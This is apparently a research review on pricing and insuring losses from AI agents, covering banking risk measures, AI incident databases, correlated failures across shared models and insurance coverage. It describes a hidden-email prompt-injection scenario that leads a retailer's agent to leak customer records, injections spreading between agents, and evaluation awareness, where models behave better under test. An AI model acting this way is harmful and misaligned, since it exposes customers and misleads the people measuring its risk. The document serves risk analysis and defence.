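The committee replaced the internal models with a standard formula based on a bank's past losses and its size, measured mainly from its income and expenses. The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years, although national regulators can choose to ignore it. The formula is much easier to check than an internal model, but it doesn't solve the problem of scarce data. Under the assumptions in its loss table, the retailer has a 27% chance of going ten years without a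 leak. Wrong refunds would then cost it an average of $2,376 a year, giving a loss component of $35,640, less than a fifth of the cost of one leak.

### What the public record contains

A company without losses of its own can look at other companies' losses. Public records of AI incidents are growing quickly. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) cites MIT AI Risk Initiative counts of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025.

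Few of these records help to price an agent. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND studied 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that 599 of the incidents concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of the lawsuits accused developers of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly. That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits of all other kinds. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies deploying AI barely appear in the data.

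That may change, because recent American lawsuits increasingly target companies that use AI in their business, whereas the first wave targeted developers, according to Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup*. But court records will still miss many failures. *Visible to the Court* (2026) found that failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of recorded incidents but had no clear counterpart in US federal court opinions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that companies settle many cases out of court, and that others take months or years to resolve.

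Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI between 2020 and 2025, nearly three times as many as in the RAND study. Patent and copyright claims made up only 23% of Gallagher Re's lawsuits. The two collections evidently differ in what they include, so an analyst could get very different frequencies by switching databases.

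Incident databases can add records late and label them misleadingly. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 records between May and July, including one about an internal Meta agent whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. That incident happened in March, so a count of March's incidents made in April would have missed it. Because labels can mislead, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyzes 1,901 incidents, identifies the companies involved from news reports and other records. For one incident, the AI Incident Database lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited.

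### Reporting bias and missing denominators

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about losses. Researchers at Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, found 821 deepfake attacks in news reports from the first half of 2026. Only 15 were corporate cases, and 14 of those came from a single publication (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk's Grok dominates alarming deepfake report*). The researchers suggest that companies fear regulators, investors and damage to their reputation. Other losses are reported to insurers but are hard to pick out from other cyber or product liability claims.

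If large losses are more likely to become public than small ones, the public record misstates both how often losses occur and how large they typically are. In this invented example, the public learns of 1% of small incidents and 80% of large ones.

| | Actual | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents costing $10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Incidents costing $1 million | 10 | 8 |
| Average cost | about $19,800 | $450,000 |

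In the example, an analyst who used the public record would underestimate the number of incidents by a factor of 56 and overestimate their average cost by a factor of 23. These errors partly cancel, so the estimated total loss would be 40% of the true loss. In practice, an analyst could not correct the estimate because nobody knows the real reporting rates.

The other missing number is the denominator, meaning how many systems were in use and how much work they did. Roughly,

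recorded incidents = systems in use × incidents per system × share recorded

The MIT count rose by a factor of 2.5 between 2023 and 2025. If the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, the incident rate per system rose by the same factor if the number of systems was constant, but halved if that number grew fivefold. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by the insurance economist Martin Eling, who found annual growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% in four databases. Eling warns against treating these rates as actuarial loss estimates because they partly reflect reporting habits, wider use and changes in what the databases cover.

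The same problem affects comparisons between safeguards. In one of Eling's databases, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. The database contains only systems that had incidents, so this difference doesn't show that supervision would halve the risk. Companies may also supervise some kinds of systems more than others.

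Older cyber records are more plentiful and can show whether a loss model has left out a type of harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* matched 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents to at least one type of loss in its model. Exposure of private or secret information appeared in 93% of them and disruption of operations in 27%. This checks only the model's categories, and the high share of exposures may reflect laws that require companies to report data breaches. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, with most work on causes and general patterns rather than on how often incidents will occur.

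### What US regulators ask of banks

Banks have formal procedures for checking their models, but the main American guidance doesn't cover AI agents. On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance. The new version covers checking whether a model's design is sound and comparing its results with later outcomes, as in a backtest. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said they planned to request information on banks' use of both. The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers, and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

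The exclusion may not cover the risk figure. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank's customer-service agent would be outside the scope, but a simulation of that agent's yearly losses seems to fit the definition. The bank would then have guidance on checking the simulation but not the agent that causes the losses.

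Many banks would struggle to do either without better records. A benchmarking study summarized on Risk.net's *Large language models (LLMs)* page found that a third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models. A bank without logs can't reconstruct how often an agent nearly made a bad payment, and may not even know whether an agent made a payment that turned out badly.

### What a company can still check

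When a bank's VaR model fails a backtest, its risk managers look for the faulty component, such as an out-of-date series of prices. *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, an opinion article by a former chief regulator, contrasts this with language models, which are harder to separate into components. The retailer can still examine the components of its risk figure, even if it can't do the same with the model.

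The earlier estimate was that staff notice two thirds of wrong refunds in time. To check this, the retailer could plant 60 wrong refunds among the real ones and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 25, the detection rate is probably between 30% and 55%, so the estimate was too high. At the observed rate of about 42%, with three quarters of detected refunds still reversible, the average cost of a wrong $500 refund rises from $250 to $344. The test would let the retailer correct this part of its loss model in a few days, without waiting for a serious incident.

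Near misses provide similar information about attacks. The next table uses the central estimates from the scenario in which a criminal hides instructions in emails.

| Stage | Expected per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign begins | 4 | 3 months |
| The hidden text reaches the agent | 2.4 | 5 months |
| The agent follows it | 0.12 | 8 years |
| The agent collects other customers' records | 0.072 | 14 years |
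| The records leave | 0.0288 | 35 years |

The expected wait for a leak is 35 years, but the retailer can check its estimate sooner by counting campaigns. If it sees 12 in the first year, an average of four a year is very hard to believe, because independent campaigns at that rate would produce 12 or more in only about one year in 1,100. Tripling the number of campaigns would cut the expected wait for a leak to about 12 years. The retailer has to count campaigns rather than alerts, because a better filter will raise more alerts even if the number of attackers stays the same. The count will also miss any campaign that nobody notices.

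For the later stages, the retailer can send its own attack emails to a copy of the agent. But a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use, which makes the measured failure rate too low. This is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra.

Comparing two controls is easier than measuring the absolute risk. Suppose the retailer randomly sends half of a month's 20,000 conversations through refund check A and the other half through check B. Check A lets 40 mistaken refunds through, and check B lets 70 through. If the checks were equally good, a gap this large would arise less than once in 200 trials. The retailer can choose A with some confidence even if the staff overlook half of all mistakes, as long as they overlook the same share for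 both checks. This ranking applies only to ordinary mistakes, and an attacker who studied check A might find it easier to get past than check B.

Finally, the retailer can score its forecasters on events that happen often enough. The Brier score is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose two analysts forecast the probability each week that mistaken refunds will exceed $1,500, and this happens in 11 weeks out of 52. If the first always says 20% and the second always says 50%, the first scores 0.167 and the second 0.25. The retailer then has a reason to trust the first analyst more on refunds.

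The same score is nearly useless for judging estimates of a catastrophe's yearly probability. If one analyst gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another 1%, and it doesn't happen that year, they score 0.000001 and 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one estimate is ten times the other. The analyst who forecast refunds better may deserve a little more trust here too, but predicting customers' complaints is not much practice for predicting a criminal's next attack.

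## Correlated losses and insurance

The retailer can't tell whether it will have a leak next year. If leaks happen independently, an insurer with 10,000 similar customers can expect about 1,320 leaks, give or take about 70, so it can charge each customer a little more than the average loss and pay for the leaks that occur. But if many customers use the same model, one flaw in it could cause leaks at all of them in the same week, and the total could be far above the insurer's estimate.

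### Why pooling works

Under the assumptions in its loss table, the retailer loses $28,776 a year on average, but on its own it would need $208,000 to be 99% sure of covering a year's losses. If 100 identical retailers pooled their losses, each would have to contribute only about $46,000 for the same certainty. With 10,000 retailers, each would contribute about $30,500, close to the average loss.

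The reason is that bad years at some retailers coincide with good years at others. If one retailer's yearly loss has a standard deviation of σ, the average loss of N independent retailers has a standard deviation of

σ/√N

For the retailer, σ is about $72,700, so the average over 10,000 retailers varies by only about $727.

### What a shared flaw does to the pool

Now suppose that all the retailers use the same model, and that each year there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in it causes one extra $200,000 leak at every retailer. Such a flaw is called a common shock. It adds only $1,000 to each retailer's average yearly loss.

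*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for what remains of the variation when the pool is very large. Let q be the probability of the shared failure, μ₁ the average loss in a year with it, and μ₀ the average loss in a year without it. As N grows, the variance of the average loss (the square of its standard deviation) approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The proof splits the variance into two parts. One comes from differences in luck between retailers in the same year and shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as before. The other comes from the difference between years with and without the flaw and doesn't depend on N. With q = 0.5% and a gap of $200,000, the standard deviation falls toward a limit of about $14,100 as more retailers join.

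Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for expected shortfall. If a common shock with probability p adds a loss of M per agent, and μ is the average of the other losses, the ES of the average loss approaches

M · p/(1 − a) + μ

where a is the probability level and p is at most 1 − a. For the retailers, the 99% ES can't fall below $200,000 × 0.5 + $28,776, or $128,776. The table applies both results to pools of different sizes. All amounts are per retailer and per year.

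| Retailers in the pool | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, shared flaw possible | 99% ES, independent | 99% ES, shared flaw possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72,700 | $74,100 | $371,000 | $383,000 |
| 100 | $7,270 | $15,900 | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| 10,000 | $727 | $14,100 | $30,700 | $130,000 |
| No limit | $0 | $14,100 | $28,776 | $128,776 |

The first row shows that the shared flaw hardly matters to a single retailer, which has no reason to care whether others suffer a leak at the same time. It does matter to anyone who bears the combined losses, such as an insurer or a large company with 100 departments that all run agents on one model.

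The 99% VaR barely reflects the danger, as with the two agents that fail together. For the pool of 10,000, it rises only from about $30,500 to $30,700 per retailer.

An insurer that charged 10,000 retailers $35,000 each would collect $350 million a year. In most years this would more than cover the claims, but in a year with the shared flaw, claims would total about $2.3 billion. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proves that if the insurer's assets per customer stay below μ₁, its chance of ruin is at least q in the limit as the number of customers grows. Selling more policies on the same terms doesn't reduce that chance, and it increases the shortfall.

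The result depends heavily on q, the chance of the shared flaw, which nobody has the data to estimate. If q were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the lowest possible ES would be $48,776 instead of $128,776.

### Partly shared risks

Real deployments share only some of their risks. In a simulation, Nagaraj and Lee calculated how much money each agent would need to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. A single agent needed $2,245. Each agent needed $153 in a group of 256 independent agents and $782 in a group of 256 agents running on the same model. The same-model group still gets some benefit from diversification, since $782 is about a third of $2,245, although Nagaraj and Lee conclude that it gets none. The simulation's parameters, too, are illustrative.

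Spreading customers over several models also reduces an insurer's tail risk. Suppose a third of the retailers use each of three models, and each model independently has a 0.5% chance of the flaw. Failures then happen about three times as often but affect a third as many retailers, and the 99% ES of a very large pool falls from $128,776 to about $96,000. The benefit is smaller if one attack works on all three models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so an insurer can't spread its customers over many more than three models.

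Losses can also spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj and Lee model a group in which a compromised agent can pass the attack to the agents it communicates with. What matters is β, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent infects. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak can reach a share S of a large group, where

S = 1 − exp(−βS)

Suppose each agent sends text to ten others on average. If each recipient has a 9% chance of following an injected instruction, β is 0.9 and an outbreak compromises about ten agents on average. If the chance is 15%, β is 1.5 and an outbreak can reach 58% of the group. A modest rise in the attack success rate can therefore turn a small loss into a very large one. The calculation assumes that agents are connected at random, but connections between real companies are not random. According to *Underwriting the Agent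 Economy*, researchers have demonstrated prompt injections that spread this way, but none had caused a major loss by July 2026.

### Pricing one run at a time

Even without common shocks, an insurer has to decide what to charge each customer. The same model can cause very different losses in different deployments, so *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes insuring individual monitored runs rather than setting one price for everyone who uses the model. In each run, one customer's agent carries out one task and leaves a trace, a record of its actions.

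The method scores each action in the trace by multiplying its irreversibility, the main factor, by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when the action happens, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the harm. Irreversibility is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion, so an action that only reads data, such as looking up 1,000 customer records, scores zero.

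A formula turns the scores into a probability of loss, and the customer's assets and contract terms determine the size of the claim. The premium is

P = (1 + θ) · E[L] + λ · CVaR₉₅(L)

Here E[L] is the expected claim, θ is a markup on it, and λ sets the charge for tail loss. The researchers give the example of an agent that repairs the way a program reads dates and then updates a live database without a trial run. Most of its ten actions only read or test, so nearly all the risk comes from the update. The formula gives a 22.1% chance of losing $29,200, for an expected loss of $6,453. With a markup of 5%, λ = 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium is

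1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 ≈ $12,324

The CVaR of $18,327 looks too low. With a 22.1% chance of a loss, all of the worst 5% of outcomes are losses, so their average should be at least $29,200, which would raise the premium to about $15,600. Checking the update first costs about $80 in the researchers' model, so either premium is a strong reason to do it.

### What the tests of this method measured

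The researchers tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated runs by four types of customer, from one that mostly looks things up to one that handles payments. A single price for every user of the model was wrong by $17,700 per run on average, while prices based on the trace and the customer were wrong by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run. They would have good reason to cancel, and the resulting adverse selection would leave the insurer with the riskier customers and force it to raise the price.

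The $569 is the average distance from the simulation's own expected losses, not from insurance claims. For each run, the simulation drew a hidden failure probability and then generated the trace as a noisy version of it. The traces were therefore informative by design, and the pricing method's estimates ranked the runs very accurately, with a correlation of 0.948. On 5,000 real traces from coding agents, the risk score was much less informative. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A failed coding task isn't necessarily an insured loss, but the result suggests that prices for real runs would be much less accurate than the simulated ones.

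The researchers also used 1,000 real coding traces to test when a person should review a run. Their rule is to require a review, or a similar check, whenever the expected saving in claims exceeds the cost of the check.

| Rule | Share of runs checked | 95% CVaR per run |
|---|---|---|
| Check every deletion, database action or payment | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Check when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

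The second rule cut the CVaR by 72% compared with no checks. A panel of AI models that recommended which runs to check achieved about the same CVaR but flagged 51.3% of the runs. Better pricing alone didn't change the CVaR, because a premium only moves a loss from the customer to the insurer.

The traces are real, but fixed rules assigned their dollar losses, using assumptions about the customer's assets and the severity of each kind of action. The researchers checked the scale of these amounts against 31 public cases, including an $812 award over an airline chatbot's mistake and a $2.3 billion cyberattack on a payment company. The 72% also depends on an assumed saving from each check, rather than on reviewers catching real mistakes. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't confirm the dollar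 amounts.

### Why only a defined role is insurable

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* limits the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and a fixed set of permissions. The retailer's agent has a defined role because it answers customers and has three tools, but a general assistant that can install new tools and choose its own tasks does not.

Part of the argument is statistical. An insurer learns the price of a run from similar runs, and the number it needs grows in proportion to

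d/Δ²

Here d is the number of features that describe a run, and Δ measures how much those features improve the price. A defined role limits d because it limits the tools and the length of a run. Without such a limit, the insurer can't say how much data would be enough.

An insurer could reduce a general agent's behavior to a few features, as statisticians often do with complicated data. The researchers reply that a policy based on such a summary would be a poor contract, because the customer wouldn't know which activities it covered and the insurer's staff couldn't explain why one run cost more than another. This argument seems stronger than the formula, which shows when there is enough data to price a run but doesn't prove that a general agent can't be priced.

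The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so it leaves out common shocks and attackers who reuse a successful trick. A defined role therefore makes ordinary losses easier to price, but it doesn't protect the insurer from a flaw in a shared model.

### Premiums that cover the tail

The charge for tail loss creates a conflict between the insurer and its customers. The researchers simulated how often one period's premiums would cover that period's claims and administrative costs without any other capital. They compared their formula with one that charges too little for tail loss.

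| Weight on tail loss (λ) | Premiums cover claims, low tail charge | Premiums cover claims, proposed formula | Simulated runs worth insuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 23.8% | 78.7% |
| 1.0 | 4.5% | 79.8% | 51.5% |

With λ = 1, the premiums still fall short in about one period in five, and nearly half the runs are no longer worth insuring. Adding checks where they save more than they cost raises the share worth insuring from 51.5% to 67.5%. Real insurers can survive some bad periods because they also have capital and buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). But reinsurers face the same problem on a larger scale if their customers all insure users of the same few models.

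### What companies can buy

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Using public material, including advertising, they found a visible position for 461 combinations of threat and product. The insurer claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of these, excluded it in 19.7%, and had an unclear position in 27.5%. They warn that actual policies may cover less than this material suggests. Limits on the specialized policies they list are modest, such as $25 million from Armilla and $50 million from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

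*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was still in older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. It can help a customer whose policy turns out to apply, but neither side knows whether it does until there is a claim, and the insurer hasn't charged for the risk.

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, from August 2026, reports that insurers are revising cyber policies although they have little claims history to guide them. Most of these policies are written for security events, such as break-ins. If the retailer's agent emails customer records to a stranger by mistake, it uses only the access the retailer gave it, so there may be no such event. Insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding AI from coverage. QBE describes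 AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" and says its cyber policies still pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

General liability policies, which cover claims by outsiders for injury or damage, are by contrast moving toward excluding generative AI. Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI and the law*, report that the standard American form has allowed insurers to exclude it since January 2026, and that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader. Leung and colleagues found less public evidence of such wide adoption. A company could therefore be covered if an agent leaks data but not if the agent's advice causes an injury, which is a reason to check each policy separately.

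### Whether insurers can cover a shared failure

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, takes the optimistic view that private insurers could offer companies billions of dollars of cover by 2030, though they would need to share incident data, agree on standards and test their customers' agents regularly. The report argues that insurers have priced the risks of new technologies with little data before, notably nuclear power in the 1970s. It also finds signs that ordinary use is becoming safer. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of AI incidents grew by about 100% a year and its index of AI use by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. However, it warns that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

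It calls the buildup of correlated losses accumulation risk. A flaw at a model provider is one source, but there are others:

- three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on
- a single court ruling could make thousands of companies liable
- a vulnerability in a widely used tool could affect all its users, as one in Salesforce's Agentforce could have done

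Insurers currently manage these risks with exclusions and low policy limits, which the report calls "blunt (but effective)". These measures protect the insurer, but a retailer whose policy excludes failures of the model provider still bears the loss from them. It would learn during a shared failure that its policy covered only its own separate accidents. The exclusion could also be difficult to enforce, because when an agent follows a hidden instruction, the cause may be a flaw in the model, the retailer's decision to let the agent email any address, or both.

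Policy limits don't remove the risk of correlated losses. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a $25 million limit, could owe up to $25 billion after a single failure that affected all of them. The cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate cited by Reuters.

According to the report, a provider's failure might do less damage than this because most developers keep a second provider's model as a backup and providers fix flaws quickly. A backup lets the retailer's agent keep working if its model goes offline, but it doesn't help if the model has already emailed the customer records to a thief.

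Leung and colleagues consider reliance on a few models the only truly new insurance problem among the threats they studied. Insurers already deal with correlated losses from hurricanes, but a hurricane is an outside event whose strength can be measured. There is no agreed scale for the severity of a faulty model update, and two companies may disagree about whether one happened. Insurers can also spread hurricane risk by covering houses in both Florida and Japan, but this doesn't work for model failures because customers in both places may use the same model.

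They find that this risk fails three of their six tests of insurability. The losses aren't independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover a failure at every customer. The second objection is overstated for an individual insurer, which can cap its total loss by limiting the number and size of its policies. The other two objections are harder to answer. None of the products they examined covered the combined losses of many insured companies.

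They discussed several possible solutions, including catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event occurs. Such a bond needs an event that anyone can verify, such as a ten-hour outage at a named provider. But the bond might then pay out for a long outage that caused few insured losses, or pay nothing for a flaw that leaked data without causing an outage. They expected insurers to begin with special limits and exclusions for failures at a provider. In August, Reuters reported that some insurers were discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many companies.

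The two papers disagree less than their tones suggest. Both treat exclusions as a natural response for now, and both expect governments to be needed for the largest losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. It bases this arrangement on the American system for nuclear accidents, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry shares about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The papers differ mainly on whether better data and testing will let private insurers take on much of the shared risk. No large shared failure has yet tested either view.

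### The $100 billion catastrophe

The most widely reported number in this debate, about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe, comes from a worst case described in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. In that scenario, the US also loses several trillion dollars in output over five years as insurers withdraw cover and companies stop using AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times article, presents the $100 billion as an estimate of what such a catastrophe could cost.

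The report's $100 billion figure is closer to an assumption than an estimate. The report doesn't derive it from the number of agents, their permissions or the chance of a shared flaw, and it gives no probability for the event. It takes the trillions from published scenarios of large cyberattacks, assuming that an AI catastrophe would resemble them. It also cites the September 11 attacks, after which insurers withdrew cover for terrorism and some construction projects stopped. By the report's figures, those attacks cost about $56 billion in lives and property and about $150 billion in total, so the total was less than three times the direct damage. Several trillion dollars would be 20 or more times the initial $100 billion, so the attacks are not a precedent for a multiple that large.

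AIUC also estimates that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion in output over a decade. It started from an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will raise American output by 5.4%, or about $1.97 trillion. The forecast depends partly on an index of how well prepared a country is for AI, on which the United States scores 0.77. AIUC assumed that weak institutions, including insurance, would lower the score to 0.71 and strong ones would raise it to 0.79, and scaled the gain in proportion. The difference between the two cases is about $205 billion. The calculation uses no insurance data, and assuming a change half as large in the index would have halved the result.

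AIUC sells insurance for AI agents, and four of the report's authors, including the lead author, work there. Several more work for insurers and brokers, but others are researchers from universities, RAND, Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS reports that some people in the insurance industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replies that companies can't adopt AI unless they know someone has measured and managed the risk.

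The commercial interest is a good reason to examine the $100 billion figure, which doesn't hold up as a forecast. But this doesn't show that the danger is small. The critics in the PYMNTS article offer no lower estimate, and insurers with much silent cover may have reasons to play the risk down. Shared failures are worth taking seriously because deployments are concentrated on a few models, which is well documented. To set a premium, an insurer would also need to know the probability of a shared failure and how many customers it would affect.

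## Reserves, permission limits and prevention

A bank facing the retailer's yearly 99% ES of $371,000 could hold that amount. About $29,000 of it is the average loss, which a bank would expect to cover out of its income. The other $342,000 would be capital, which banks hold to cover losses in years much worse than average.

Capital works because VaR and ES both obey a rule that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath required of risk measures alongside subadditivity:

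ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

Here X is the company's gain over the period, so a loss is negative, and m is cash that the company adds. Each dollar added lowers the risk figure by a dollar. If the retailer has already set aside $100,000, it needs another $271,000. *Existence, uniqueness and stability of optimal portfolios of eligible assets* (2017) describes a risk measure as the smallest amount of capital a company needs to add for its position to pass a regulator's test, so a company that has raised part of that amount needs only the rest.

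### Why safeguards don't add up like dollars

Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent of capital. They call their paper preliminary and its numbers illustrative.

One argument against holding a single reserve for all of an agent's harms is that the harms share no unit. Another is that a company limits those harms with human review, tools for reversing mistakes, narrower permissions and emergency stops, which can't replace one another as dollars can. The retailer can't use spare hours of refund review to recover leaked records. Even a single safeguard doesn't offset losses at a fixed rate. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, extra review lowered the 99% VaR of a customer session by $4,056 per unit when there was little review and by $589 per unit when there was already a lot.

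Finally, some harm can't be undone. This is a good objection to relying on a reserve for leaked records, but it is weaker for payments that can't be recovered, which Nagaraj and Lee also count. A bank often can't recover a defaulted loan either, and it holds capital for that reason. If the retailer's agent sends $5,000 to a stranger, a $5,000 reserve leaves the retailer as well off as it planned to be.

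In place of a dollar figure, they propose a set-valued risk measure:

ρ(X) = {m : X(m) ∈ A}

Now m is a combination of safeguards, X(m) is the harm that remains with those safeguards in place, and A contains every level of harm the company will accept. The result is the set of all combinations that are good enough. The idea comes from markets where exchanging one reserve asset for another is costly, so a bank might need to know which combinations of dollars and yen are sufficient. *Multivariate risk measures* (2013) shows how to construct such sets from ordinary risk measures that give one number.

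Nagaraj and Lee calculated the set for an agent with two safeguards, review and recovery. About 53% of the combinations they tried were acceptable, but with too little review, no amount of recovery was enough. They used VaR for the financial limit of $2,500 per session. When they used ES with the same limit, no combination was acceptable, because ES includes the size of rare, very large payments, which VaR leaves out. A company that adopts a set-valued measure therefore still has to choose between VaR and ES, and its agent might be acceptable under one but not the other.

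### What carries over from banking

Nagaraj and Lee go through bank practice item by item. The table condenses their verdicts.

| Bank practice | Counterpart for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by risk | Yes |
| Separate teams to build, check and audit | The same | Yes |
| Reverse stress test | The same, starting from a catastrophe | Yes, and it matters more |
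| Independent challenge of a model | Red-teaming | Partly, because attackers adapt |
| Continuous monitoring | Logs and checks after each model update | Partly, because conditions change and models may recognize tests |
| Expected-loss formula | Expected-harm formula | In structure, but the factors rise together in an attack |
| Stress scenarios | A range of attackers, weighted by the cost of each attack | In a changed form |
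| Diversification | Running many agents | No, if they share a model |
| Capital | Safeguards | No |
| One dollar held offsets one dollar lost | None | No |

The practices that carry over best from finance are organizational, such as assigning who keeps the list of agents and who has the authority to stop one. A company can adopt them without a risk figure. A simulation of 256 agents from the same work showed that its verdict on diversification is too harsh.

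### The theorem on irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detection and recovery can't satisfy a strict enough limit on irreversible harm, however much a company spends on them. The proof splits the loss from a session into a part that the company can recover and a part that it can't. At best, unlimited detection and recovery bring the recoverable part down to zero. The irreversible part stays the same, so the ES of the total can't fall below the ES of that part. If an irreversible event has probability p and costs at least θ, then

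ES_a(L) ≥ θ · min{1, p/(1 − a)}

In the example, the irreversible event is an external payment of at least $50,000, which has a probability of about 0.594% per session under the worst attacker considered. The ES at the 99% level is therefore at least $50,000 × 0.594% / 1%, or about $29,700. Most of the simulated payments were well above $50,000, so the actual minimum ES was $147,979. The company could meet its ES limit of $2,500 only by blocking nearly all such payments, and the cheapest acceptable design blocked about 99% of them.

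The main attraction of this calculation is that a designer can do it before building anything. But it assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action. This is false for a payment held for human approval, because the money doesn't move until someone has looked at the request. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge the problem. If review stops a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum ES falls to (1 − q) times its original value.

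In the simulation, a reviewer who looked at a harmful action blocked it 90% of the time. If the reviewer saw every large payment, the minimum would fall from $147,979 to about $14,800. That is still too high, and reducing it to $2,500 would require review to stop 98.3% of the harmful ones. An employee might manage that with three large payments a day to approve, but probably not with three hundred, especially if an attacker had written the explanations attached to them.

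Elsewhere in the paper, Nagaraj and Lee treat it as prevention to send an irreversible action through a separate process with its own authorization. The theorem holds under this definition, but it is less surprising, since almost anything that stops a payment beforehand counts as prevention. It is still useful for budgeting. Faster alarms and better recovery cannot bring back an irreversible payment, so a company worried about such payments should spend its money on stopping them.

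The theorem also doesn't show that a reserve would fail, because it compares the loss with a limit the company has chosen and leaves out any cash the company might hold against losses above that limit. For payments, the company could raise the limit and hold more cash.

### The case for pricing harm in money

A leak costs the retailer money, even if its customers' loss isn't financial. The retailer must pay lawyers, fines and compensation, and it goes bankrupt if it can't, so a reserve against those bills is sensible.

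Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, point out that other industries routinely provide financial protection in case work goes wrong. Builders post performance bonds, and doctors carry liability insurance. Courts and insurers have to set a monetary value on the harm from a botched operation, even though a malpractice payment doesn't undo it.

They propose similar arrangements for agents. A third party holds the user's fee in escrow until someone has verified the work. If the agent needs the user's money before it can start, an underwriter can charge a premium, require the agent's provider to post collateral, and promise to reimburse a loss up to a limit. In their example, a user who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars pays a premium of 20 cents, and the provider posts $1 as collateral. They model only monetary assets. They call the extension to other assets straightforward,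 but they also say it depends heavily on context and the person affected, which suggests it may be harder than they claim.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to single actions. Before an agent acts, software makes a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe alternative, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. If that amount fits within the remaining reserve, the action goes ahead and the reserve shrinks. Otherwise, the software uses the alternative. Chen tested this on five simulated customer-service scenarios.

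| Control | Share of the agent's authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve of 700 units | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve of 100 units | 20% | $13 |

The agent could hardly do anything, which makes the $13 figure less impressive. The reserve of 700 units is the fairest comparison with the fixed cap, and it allowed slightly more activity while halving the loss. This is a real advantage of pricing actions in a common unit, but five invented scenarios can't show how large it would be in practice. Chen also concedes that no budget can price the reversal of a commitment to a third party.

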